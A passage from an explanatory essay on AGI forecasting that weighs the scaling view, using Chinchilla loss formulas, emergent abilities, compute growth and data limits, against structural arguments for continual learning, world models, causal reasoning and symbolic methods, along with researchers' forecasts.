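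Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Even a perfect model cannot know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a model of limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

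The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed much of the data from a published graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, and they support the advice to increase model size and data together.

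With these constants, we can calculate the effect of using ten times the compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so N and D each grow by a factor of √10.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Distance above the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |
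| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.046 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than 3%. Chinchilla's uncertainty is equivalent to choosing between 7.2 equally likely tokens, compared with 6.8 for the larger model and 6.2 for an ideal predictor. The improvement looks much larger as a share of the avoidable error, since each tenfold increase removes about a third of it. Both descriptions are correct, but we can't infer from either what the larger model can do.

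Nobody has derived this formula from first principles, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local descriptions of data rather than universal theorems. The formula also becomes less accurate the further one extrapolates it, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026). But *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in models with only 4 million parameters, where earlier researchers had often missed it. No law was visible when each size was tested with 4 combinations of training settings, but the law was accurate with 256. A pattern that holds from 4 million parameters to many billions will probably hold through the next tenfold increase.

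### From better prediction to wider ability

Early in training, a model can reduce its prediction errors by learning spelling and common phrases. Later, more of the remaining errors are in text such as the answer to a sum or the diagnosis after a list of symptoms, which take some arithmetic or medicine to predict. This is the main reason to expect that training a model to predict text will produce general abilities, and such training has worked far better than most people expected.

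It is also the weakest step in the argument. Loss is an average over all tokens, so almost any particular skill can have little effect on it. Suppose a skill affects one token in 10,000, and learning it reduces the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The average loss falls by only 0.0004, less than a hundredth of the reduction from the first tenfold increase in the table. Even an exactly correct scaling law would therefore give no indication of when a model will learn that skill.

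Performance on actual tasks is much less regular than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. More encouragingly, models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their loss is the same, even if their sizes and designs differ. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on this result. But researchers often can't tell in advance which abilities come with which loss.

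Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called abilities "emergent" if larger models have them and smaller ones lack them. They catalogued 137 of them. Typically, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and then scores rise sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Take addition problems with ten-digit answers. A marker who gives credit only for a completely correct answer will see a jump even if the model improves steadily at each digit. If errors on different digits are independent, the scores are:

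| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When an answer counts only if every digit is right, improving from 50% to 70% accuracy on each digit looks like almost no progress, while improving from 90% to 99% looks like a breakthrough. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, most of the apparent jumps in ability became smooth curves.

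Changing how answers are scored does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam using two continuous measures, one of which was the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Performance still began to rise sharply once loss fell below a certain level. Whether a jump appears can also depend on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of the same models on addition with different random starting points. At many sizes, the copies split into a group that could handle longer problems and a group that could not. Anyone who trained one copy at each size might see a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on which copies they got.

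*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) argues that the dispute relies too much on test scores. It proposes looking inside the network for a new mechanism, such as a compact procedure for carrying digits, and checking whether interfering with it removes the ability. Researchers have done this for only a handful of the 137 abilities.

Whoever is right about the curves, strict marking is often what matters in practice. An invoice with one wrong digit out of ten is still wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without an error 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it will do so 90% of the time. Steady progress in reliability can therefore produce a sudden and real increase in usefulness for anyone paying for the work.

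Smooth curves support the scaling view for abilities that are already improving. They provide little evidence about an ability on which every model scores zero, even under lenient scoring, because there is no curve to extend. On the ten-domain profile, for example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing long-term memories.

### The bitter lesson and the universal predictor

The scaling view depends on the claim that prediction will eventually produce *all* the abilities of a general intelligence. There are two main arguments for this, one from the history of AI and one from theory.

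Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" makes the historical argument for scaling. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision spent years building human knowledge into their programs. In each field, search and learning, which are general methods that can make use of more computing power, eventually outperformed those programs.

*From AGI to ASI* restates the argument in terms of search. Learning is a search through possible models of the world, and planning is a search through possible futures, so more compute means more search and perhaps more intelligence. But brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one turn further ahead takes about 35 times the work, and ten times the compute would not be enough to do it. Chess programs became so strong largely because they also got better at ignoring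 bad moves.

Sutton's examples are good evidence against writing rules by hand, but weaker evidence for language models in particular, because the next general method to benefit from more compute might be a different one. Sutton has agreed with Marcus about the limits of language models, so one can accept the bitter lesson and still reject the scaling view.

The theoretical argument starts from an ideal predictor called Solomonoff induction. It predicts using every computer program that could have produced the data so far, giving more weight to shorter programs and discarding any that make a wrong prediction. After 2, 4, 6, 8, it would give far more weight to "add two" than to the fourth-degree polynomial that gives 58 next. On average over all computable sources of data, no other predictor makes fewer errors. Combining this predictor with a planner gives AIXI, the agent with the highest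 possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but pretraining may approximate it. Internet training data includes recipes, chess games, court judgments and computer code. To continue one of these documents well, a model has to infer from the opening lines what kind of process is producing the text and predict what that process will do next. A larger model trained on more kinds of data can represent more of these processes. In principle, further scaling could produce a universal predictor, with planning coming from reinforcement learning and reasoning at the time of use.

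This argument makes it harder to claim that next-token prediction is too simple a task to produce intelligence, because a perfect predictor of everything people write would need to understand a great deal. But the theory describes a limit, and a forecaster needs to know how quickly models approach it. Known brute-force approximations of AIXI need enormous increases in compute for modest gains. AIXI also corresponds to the whole training process rather than the resulting model, because AIXI never stops learning and a trained model's weights are fixed. *From AGI to ASI* calls the theoretical case "neither complete nor conclusive", which seems right.

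### How fast effective compute is growing

*From AGI to ASI* estimates the growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly rates:

- Hardware gives 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year.
- Spending on hardware grows 2.5 times.
- Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3.

Multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 gives 11.25, which the paper rounds down to ten. At tenfold growth a year, effective compute increases a thousandfold in three years and ten-billionfold in a decade. If the loss formula continued to hold, the remaining avoidable error would shrink by about a third each year.

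All three rates are uncertain. The figure of 3 for algorithms comes partly from image recognition, where researchers measured how much less compute it took each year to match a 2012 system. A more recent estimate for modern models is about 6, which would raise the total from 11 to more than 22.

Together, the first two rates multiply computing power by 3.75 each year, before any improvement in algorithms. Sarma and colleagues give a somewhat higher growth rate for the compute used to train leading models, roughly four to six times a year since 2010.

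Suppose computing power grew 2.5 times a year instead of 3.75, while algorithms kept improving threefold. Effective compute would then grow 7.5 times a year instead of 11.25, and a thousandfold increase would take about 3.4 years instead of 2.9. This would delay AGI by months, a small change compared with the disagreement over what AGI requires. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, effective compute would grow 15 times a year even with the slower growth in computing power. The largest training runs could also grow faster than the total supply of computing power, at least for a while, if a few companies bought a larger share of the chips.

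Better algorithms account for about 45% of the growth in the original estimate, measured in orders of magnitude, so this part of "scaling" depends on research. *From AGI to ASI* attributes most of this progress to many small improvements, which fits the definition of the scaling view used here. But researchers still have to discover those improvements, and a company can't order three times as many of them for next year the way it can order chips.

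### Running out of text and money

Increasing compute a thousandfold under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule takes about 32 times as much text. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the available stock of high-quality public text written by people between 2026 and 2032. Under the loss formula, a larger model alone would not make up for the shortage. A model of unlimited size trained only on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.892, slightly worse than the 1.886 a developer could reach with 100 times Chinchilla's compute by increasing both model size and data.

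Developers can train on the same text more than once, although *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) explains that each repetition helps less than the one before. They can also use video and audio. The most promising way to address the data shortage is for models to produce their own training data, but when researchers did this naively, by repeatedly training models on their own output, the models stopped improving and sometimes became worse.

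AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, shows how a system can improve by training on its own output. It reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. In each position, it used search to find a better move than its neural network first suggested, then trained the network on the better moves, which improved its suggestions for the next round. A language model can do something similar by reasoning at length about a problem, checking the answer and training on the solutions that worked.

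Solutions are easy to check in chess, programming and much of mathematics, and developers can generate as many problems in those fields as their compute allows. Checking a legal strategy or a hiring decision is much harder. The data shortage is therefore unlikely to stop progress in fields where a computer can mark the work. Whether skills learned there carry over to fields where it can't is a more serious uncertainty for the scaling view than the total amount of text.

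Growth in spending has a more obvious limit. According to Sarma and colleagues, the largest technology companies were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. If that amount grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would pass $11 trillion after four years, more than a third of current US annual output. Spending cannot grow that fast for long unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

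Slower growth in spending would delay scaling but not end it. Even if spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still increase effective compute by 1.5 × 3, or 4.5 times, a year. A tenfold increase would take about 18 months instead of a little under a year. Running existing systems would also get cheaper. At the more cautious rate of a fourfold fall in cost each year, a task that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years. But chips also have to exchange data with memory and with one another, and this can take up a larger share of the time as models grow, so buying ten times as many chips may not provide ten times the useful compute.

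### What counts as scaling now

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe pretraining. They have no term for training with rewards or for the time a model spends thinking about a question, and developers now put a great deal of compute into both. *From AGI to ASI* reports that over the past year, later stages of training, including reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have started to match and overtake pretraining in compute use.

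Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have made the scaling view more plausible because they let developers turn compute into ability when they are short of text. Pretraining rewards a model for imitating what people write, including their mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning can reward it for correct answers. A model that can reason for an hour can also solve problems it could not solve in one attempt, without a larger network.

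The scaling view has also become harder to define. Its narrowest form held that larger pretraining runs would be enough, and hardly anyone still defends that. *From AGI to ASI*, which is generally sympathetic to scaling, says that pretraining alone will not produce AGI. It lists several missing ingredients, including continual learning, much longer working memory and more reliable decision-making. But it classes them as "evolutions" of existing methods, because many researchers are already working on them with the largest models. It reserves "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as a completely new kind of network.

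By that classification, a laboratory could solve continual learning and call it a success for scaling. Daniel, the imaginary forecaster who thinks AGI needs continual learning, would say the same result proved him right. They would disagree about whose view was right even though they agreed on all the facts. Under the definitions used here, the result would support Daniel's view, because continual learning changes how a system learns. The number of people working on it doesn't make it an incremental improvement.

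### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known representative of the scaling view. He was a co-author of the 2020 scaling-law paper while at OpenAI. Sarma and colleagues classify him as a "scaling maximalist", someone who expects more compute and AI-assisted research to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. (Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027* is their most detailed example of the position.)

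In October 2024, Amodei wrote that what he calls powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei predicted that models would match Nobel laureates across multiple fields within one to two years. He expects AI that is good at coding and research to help build its successors, so his forecasts depend on more than larger training runs.

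The 2024 statement is almost impossible to refute because "could come as early as" gives only the earliest date. The 2025 statement is much easier to refute, and the period it predicts has already begun. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the midpoint of the forecast range moved about half a year later. That is a small change for a forecast of this kind, and many other forecasters have moved their dates earlier by much more.

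Amodei's standard is also high. A system at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields would be far above the median professional, so anyone who accepted his forecast but set a lower bar for AGI would have to expect AGI even sooner. His forecast looks good in mathematics, where *From AGI to ASI* already lists an AI-generated proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, among the results of current systems. But answers are easiest to check in mathematics, so success there is weaker evidence about fields such as medicine.

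Others take the scaling route seriously without being confident in it. *From AGI to ASI*, by a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg, says present methods may develop fairly smoothly into AGI by gaining new components, but does not rule out a fundamental obstacle. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, write that "nobody knows" what AI still needs. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), part of the online material for their book, they suggest that "just a little bit more scale" might be enough, as it may have been for human brains compared with those of chimpanzees, or that AI might need one new algorithm or four more breakthroughs.

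### What would prove the scaling view wrong?

Further improvement on benchmarks will not settle the matter, because people on both sides expect it. Sarma and colleagues suggest testing whether models whose training runs cost $10 billion or more do well on new kinds of problems, questions about cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps. If performance on those stays poor despite huge increases in compute, that would be serious evidence against the scaling view. They acknowledge that designing such tests is itself an unsolved problem.

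A bet between Ruth and Daniel would need more exact terms. Ruth expects scaling to produce AGI by early 2031. Even at the slower assumed growth rate of 7.5 times a year, effective compute would be nearly 4,000 times today's level by then. Suppose they agree to place an AI agent in the accounts department of a company with strange, mostly unwritten rules. The agent can keep unlimited notes, but its weights must stay fixed. To pass, it must improve at the job over six months about as much as a good new employee would.

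If the agent passes, Daniel was wrong to think that this kind of learning needs a new method. If it still makes the mistakes it made in its first month despite 4,000 times the compute, Ruth was wrong. She was also wrong if a laboratory gets it to pass by letting the weights change as it works, even if the laboratory calls this scaling.

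## Why might new structural capabilities be needed?

Daniel's side of the bet depends on one missing ability, but people who hold the structural view have proposed several. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* lists persistent memory, causal reasoning and continual learning as the abilities that critics most often say scaling alone does not provide. Other common proposals are world models, learning from a few examples and choosing one's own problems. The reason scaling would fail differs for each ability, and some of the reasons are much better than others.

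### Continual learning

The most straightforward argument for the structural view comes from continual learning. A model whose weights are fixed after training can't update them during use, even if it has a hundred times as many parameters. This argument is based on how developers build the systems and doesn't require a guess about what networks can represent.

Developers could in principle keep training a model after its release. The difficulty is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning something new damages what the network already knew, because the same weights store both. Suppose a network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned weights of 1 and 1, so that it outputs 2 when both inputs are 1. Now it has to learn to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training on the new case alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because the second input is zero. The network then outputs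 4 for the original inputs. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both cases right, but to find them the network has to train on the old case alongside the new one. Developers can't retrain a large model on everything it has learned each time it needs to learn something new, such as one customer's filing system.

Researchers have tried mixing a sample of the old material into new training, protecting the weights that matter most for old skills, and storing new memories in a separate module. Nobody has made any of these methods work well enough to give an ordinary AI office agent a memory like a person's.

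The scaling side answers that the weights may not need to change, because a model can already learn from its *context*, the text it takes into account at one time, and developers keep making contexts longer. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, quote Amodei making this argument in August 2025. He added that a model could even update its weights during the context, and that such ideas were "very close to the ideas we have now". Khoja and Hiscott doubt that long contexts are practical over weeks or months. A worker with amnesia who read a diary every morning could do a good deal, but the diary would keep getting longer, and notes about how a colleague negotiates are a poor substitute for having learned to negotiate. Longer contexts make room for a longer diary, and Ruth and Daniel are betting on whether they can also replace learning the skill.

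*Continual Learning* goes further and argues that the lack of progress here makes AGI's arrival impossible to predict. That seems too strong. An unsolved problem makes a forecast less certain, but a forecaster can still say that a problem is more likely to be solved within ten years if thousands of well-funded people are working on it than if a dozen are.

### World models and the case against predicting tokens

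The best-known advocate of world models is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), he left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and his new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion. He is the company's executive chairman and a professor at New York University (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026).

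In *World Models* (2026), his slides for an April lecture at Brown University, LeCun asked why AI can write code and pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he made the same point in Seoul on 12 October. He said that predicting the next token works well for programming and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much less predictable.

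The argument is that video is harder to predict than text. A language model chooses from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so it can give each one a probability. A model can't do this for every possible video frame, because even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. A developer can instead train the model to predict each pixel's brightness, but this goes wrong when the future is uncertain. Suppose a white ball on a black background is about to bounce left or right with equal probability. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is a half-bright ball in both places, which will not happen. Most of the pixels in a real scene are also irrelevant. A driver needs to predict where the car in front will be, but not how each leaf on the roadside trees will move.

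LeCun's alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which never tries to predict the pixels. An *encoder* turns the current image, x, into a list of numbers, s(x), that represents what is in it. It does the same for the image a moment later, y. A *predictor*, P, takes s(x) and the action in between, a, and estimates s(y). Training reduces this error:

error = ‖P(s(x), a) − s(y)‖²

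Because the comparison is between representations, the encoder can leave out the leaves without penalty. But if it turned every image into the same numbers, the error would be zero and the representations would contain no information about the images. Training therefore has to include another rule that keeps the representations of different scenes distinct. Mila's *Yann Lecun* page lists EB-JEPA, an open-source library for building models of this kind.

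A system with a good world model can plan by trying out actions in its head, so to speak. To clear a table, a robot would encode the scene, predict the result of several possible movements, and pick the one whose predicted result is closest to a clear table. It would then make the first movement, look again and repeat. LeCun also wants plans at several levels, so that a person going to another city picks a train before thinking about which foot to put on the doorstep. In a transcript in *AMI not AGI?*, he lists this with lasting memory and learning physics from video. (He avoids the term "AGI" because he thinks human intelligence is specialised.)

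LeCun considers language models essentially a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence (Brown University, 2026), and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he said much the same in July. Supporters of scaling reply that developers can cut images and video into tokens too, so a token predictor isn't confined to text, and that a model may need some picture of the world to predict text about it. Evidence from 2025 suggests that this picture was poor. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether events in a video were physically possible. But LeCun's approach has not yet been shown to do better at scale. According to Tech Times, preprints from his circle in late May 2026 supported its training target with proofs but also found that current models are still brittle.

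How much LeCun's argument delays an AGI forecast depends on what the forecaster's definition requires. Omar, who would count a system as AGI if it could do a week's work in any office job, can accept LeCun's point about dinner tables without changing his forecast, but a forecaster whose definition includes nursing and plumbing would have to predict a later date if they accepted it.

### Causal reasoning

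Causal reasoning means working out what would happen if somebody intervened, which can differ from what usually happens. For example, a hospital might have records of 200 patients, half of them severely ill, which show that doctors gave a drug mostly to the severe cases.

| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
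| **All** | **100** | **33 (33%)** | **100** | **18 (18%)** |

Patients who took the drug died almost twice as often overall, yet within each group, those who took it died less often. If the differences within the groups are causal, giving the drug to everyone would result in 45 deaths, and giving it to nobody would result in 60. A model that had learned only the bottom row would predict deaths in this hospital well but would wrongly advise against the drug. A million more records of the same kind would make the 33% and the 18% more precise but would not correct the advice.

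Scaling may not supply causal understanding if systems only take in text or video passively. According to the report of a panel set up by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), such systems typically learn correlations, while a system that acts in the world can form causal models, test them and revise them. Developers could let systems experiment, or build in explicit diagrams of what causes what. The report adds that a body is a sufficient basis for learning causes but isn't strictly necessary.

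This argument is weaker than it was when models learned only from text. Medical papers explain how to correct for severity of illness, and a model trained on them can make the correction. An agent that changes one line of a program and runs it again is performing an experiment. Reinforcement learning also trains a system on the results of its own actions. Sarma and colleagues note that models still fail on unfamiliar tasks and reason inconsistently over several steps, but that people disagree about whether more scaling will fix this. These failures may reflect poor reliability more than a missing capability.

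### Learning from a few examples

A system is *sample-efficient* if it needs little experience to learn something. Chollet defines intelligence as this kind of efficiency. *35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5* gives human examples, such as learning to drive in a few dozen hours, learning how to do a new job and spotting the trick in a hard mathematical problem. It suggests that these may not be the same skill, and that "sample efficiency" may be a crude label for several intertwined skills.

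Larger models learn more from the same text, so scaling improves sample efficiency somewhat. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model ten times Chinchilla's size would need roughly 390 billion tokens to reach the same loss, instead of 1.4 trillion, and an infinitely large one would still need roughly 190 billion. A teenager has heard and read something like 100 million words. On this measure, a model improved by size alone would always need more than a thousand times as much text as a person.

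This calculation is about learning to predict internet text from scratch, which teenagers don't do. Proponents of scaling prefer to count how many examples a trained model needs to learn its next task, and by that measure models do much better. Even so, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on Chollet's puzzles, finds that leading models come close to human scores on the first version with roughly 20 to 40 times the human effort, and do much worse on later versions. It concludes that both scaling and new mechanisms are needed. The most successful approaches combine what a network has learned with an efficient search through explicit combinations of simple steps.

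### Marcus and symbolic rules

Gary Marcus has argued for a combination of that general kind since long before language models. A *symbolic* system works with explicit rules that contain variables, such as "Repeat whatever you are given." Anyone who understands that rule can apply it to a word they've never heard.

An old example from Marcus shows how a neural network can miss the rule behind its training examples. He trained a simple network to repeat binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. Given an odd number, the network changed the last digit to 0. It had learned that the last digit is always 0, and since this was true of every training example, more even numbers would not have helped. A person shown a few of the same examples would immediately guess that the rule is to repeat the number.

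Marcus's remedy is *neurosymbolic* AI, in which neural networks handle perception and rough judgement, and symbolic parts handle rules, facts and logical steps. The idea has considerable academic support. Of the people who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of those needed to reach human-level reasoning.

The scaling side can point out that its own agents already use symbolic tools, such as calculators and programs that the agents write and run. When a language model writes a proof and a symbolic proof checker verifies each line, the combination looks a lot like what Marcus asked for, and he could fairly claim some credit. But the language model is an ordinary large model, and developers connected it to the checker without a new theory of the mind. If this kind of hybrid is enough, the symbolic part of AGI is mostly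 here already, but that isn't true if the rules have to be inside the network, where they would guide all of its reasoning.

### Setting one's own problems

Herbert Roitblat raises a different objection, that people do most of the work before the model starts. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) lists 17 human contributions to what a model achieves, including the training data, the network's layers, the choice of problems and the prompt. The only contribution it lists for the machine is adjusting the model's parameters.

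Roitblat builds on the idea of a *well-structured problem*, which has a known starting point, a known goal, a set of permitted moves and a way to test a solution. Chess has all four, but "do something about climate change" has none, and a large part of the work is deciding whether to cut emissions, remove carbon or build flood barriers. People usually turn a problem like this into a well-structured one before they give it to a machine.

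Some puzzles also need an insight that no step-by-step search provides. One example is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners cut off, which leaves 62 squares. Someone could try arrangements for years without learning that it's impossible. The insight is that each domino covers one black square and one red one. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, which the dominoes can't cover. The same insight works at once on a larger board, where the search would have to begin again. Roitblat thinks a model can repeat this solution because people have published it, but couldn't solve a puzzle of this type whose answer nobody knows.

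That last claim has not held up. *From AGI to ASI* lists an AI-generated proof that solutions of a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, alongside the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Nobody had published those answers for a model to repeat. But people had posed the questions, so Roitblat's wider point still holds.

His list of 17 is less damaging than it looks, because nobody chooses the number of layers in their own cortex, and most employees get most of their problems from somebody else. A better test would be to give an agent a vague aim, such as "find out why customers are leaving", and see whether it settles on a sensible question, picks a way to measure the answer and notices when the measure is misleading. There is no obvious reason a larger model couldn't get better at this, but this skill is hard to train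 because a grader would first have to know which questions were worth asking.

### The structural camp and its dates

Agreeing that something is missing leaves plenty of room to disagree about dates. Sarma and colleagues divide what they call "paradigm shift advocates" into a nearer end, who want targeted innovations and expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and a sceptical end, who think deep learning has fundamental limits and expect it in the 2050s or later. They place Marcus towards the sceptical end. (The dates describe the group and are not a forecast that Marcus made.)

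LeCun's best-known estimate is earlier than either range might suggest. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later possibilities. More recently, he has repeated his diagnosis more often than this estimate.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that an age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research. He thought models generalise much worse than people do, and he estimated that a system that learns as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away. Sutton had argued to Patel two months earlier that language models imitate people and have no goals of their own in the world. He proposes an agent that learns continually from the results of its own actions. Chollet left Google in 2024 and co-founded a laboratory, Ndea, to combine deep learning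 with a search for short programs that explain a few examples.

People who hold the structural view don't always forecast a late date for AGI. According to Khoja and Hiscott, Hassabis named memory as a key missing capability in August 2025. In October 2026 he put AGI two to three years away, so he evidently expects somebody to find what is missing soon.

The most widely quoted evidence of general opinion is a survey that AAAI published in March 2025. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Fortune (2025) took this as support for LeCun's view.

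The survey had 475 respondents. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Respondents could skip topics. About 55% (roughly 260 people) answered the questions on reasoning and 31% (roughly 150) answered those on embodied AI, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. They also answered before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026. And "current approaches" covers all of AI, so a respondent who thought language models needed a slightly better memory and one who thought deep learning was a mistake could both have chosen "very unlikely".

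*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still finds a "relatively broad consensus" that today's recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI. This is probably better evidence than the survey, because the paper comes from a team at one of the companies doing the scaling. But the consensus leaves open how much the recipe has to change.

### How large is the missing piece?

*From AGI to ASI* calls continual learning an "evolution" of present methods because so many researchers are already pursuing it. A "paradigm shift", such as analogue hardware or a new way to train networks, is much harder to foresee and is likely to come only after the evolutions stop working.

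The distinction is useful for forecasting because a problem that many people are working on is likely to be solved sooner. It is less useful for deciding between Ruth and Daniel, because world models appear on both sides of it. They count as an evolution when they emerge in an agent or a developer adds them to one, and as a possible paradigm shift when the system represents the world explicitly.

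Khoja and Hiscott measure the size of an advance by comparing it with past ones. The smallest advances are business-as-usual engineering. A "standard breakthrough" is about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024, and a paradigm shift is as large as the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. They then go through the gaps in the ten-domain profile, which Khoja helped to write.

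| Gap | State of models in 2025 | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | Score rose from 43.8% to 70.8% in 15 months (people: 88.9%) | Ordinary |
| Intuitive physics | Slightly better than chance | Probably ordinary |
| Memory for spaces | Score rose from 38.8% to 59.7%, still below people | Ordinary |
| Invented facts | GPT-5 made up over 30% of answers on a hard test, Claude models far fewer | Ordinary |
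| Continual learning | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | Standard breakthrough |

Some apparent reasoning failures may come from poor visual perception. Models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they got the puzzles as text. Enlarging a puzzle without changing its logic also made models much worse at solving it, though this would hardly affect a person.

Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Long-term memory storage is worth 10 points, so no system can score above 95% without earning at least half of them. In a later note on the Khoja and Hiscott essay, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident. Shortly before the essay appeared, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy said that AGI was about a decade away.

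The case is good for abilities that were already improving. It is weakest for intuitive physics, where a score near chance gives no trend to extend and the argument is mostly that better models tend to improve at everything. Judging each gap separately can also hide the chance that at least one will remain. If five independent advances each had an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, the chance of getting all five would be only 33%. The advances are surely not independent, since the same money and models help with all of them, but AGI still can't arrive before the slowest one.

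### Could AI find the missing design?

Supporters of scaling can also reply that, even if Daniel is right about continual learning, scaling might produce systems good enough at AI research to invent whatever scaling can't supply. A laboratory could run a million copies of an automated researcher to look for a better way to learn.

AI research suits automated testing better than most fields. A new learning method is code, so a computer can run it and score the results without human judgment. AI systems have already found faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and improvements to chip circuits, both of which *From AGI to ASI* lists as achievements.

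Sarma and colleagues describe the opposing view, that current systems may lack the capacity to invent the designs that would replace them. On this view, people will have to make the fundamental breakthroughs, because these require creative leaps that current systems can't reliably make. Patel is blunter in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he compares the plan to have AI find the algorithm for general intelligence to the joke about the shopkeeper who loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. Human researchers have looked for that algorithm for most of a century, and he finds it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn will find it for them. Patel also thinks the laboratories' behaviour shows that they don't really expect automated researchers soon, since if they did, they wouldn't need to train so many particular job skills into their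 models beforehand.

Patel's objection is weaker than it seems, because an inventor doesn't need the ability that the invention provides. People who couldn't fly built aeroplanes, and a system that forgets everything overnight could still devise a learning rule that lets other systems remember. The more serious worry is that people get better at research over months. An automated researcher that can't develop a sense of which experiments are worth running may run many competent experiments on the wrong question. Good notes might prevent this, since scientists already rely on papers to pass on knowledge. If notes aren't enough, automated researchers would need the ability to learn over months in order to work out how to build that ability.

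Researchers who test AI agents on open-ended research have mixed expectations of them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) asked twelve of its co-authors, before the experiments began, how likely a June 2026 agent was to produce a paper that would satisfy the original researchers. Seven put it at 30% or less, four between 40% and 60%, and one at 95%. If the agent fell short, seven of the twelve expected the cause to be a lack of creativity and judgement, and only one expected it to be trouble carrying out the work.

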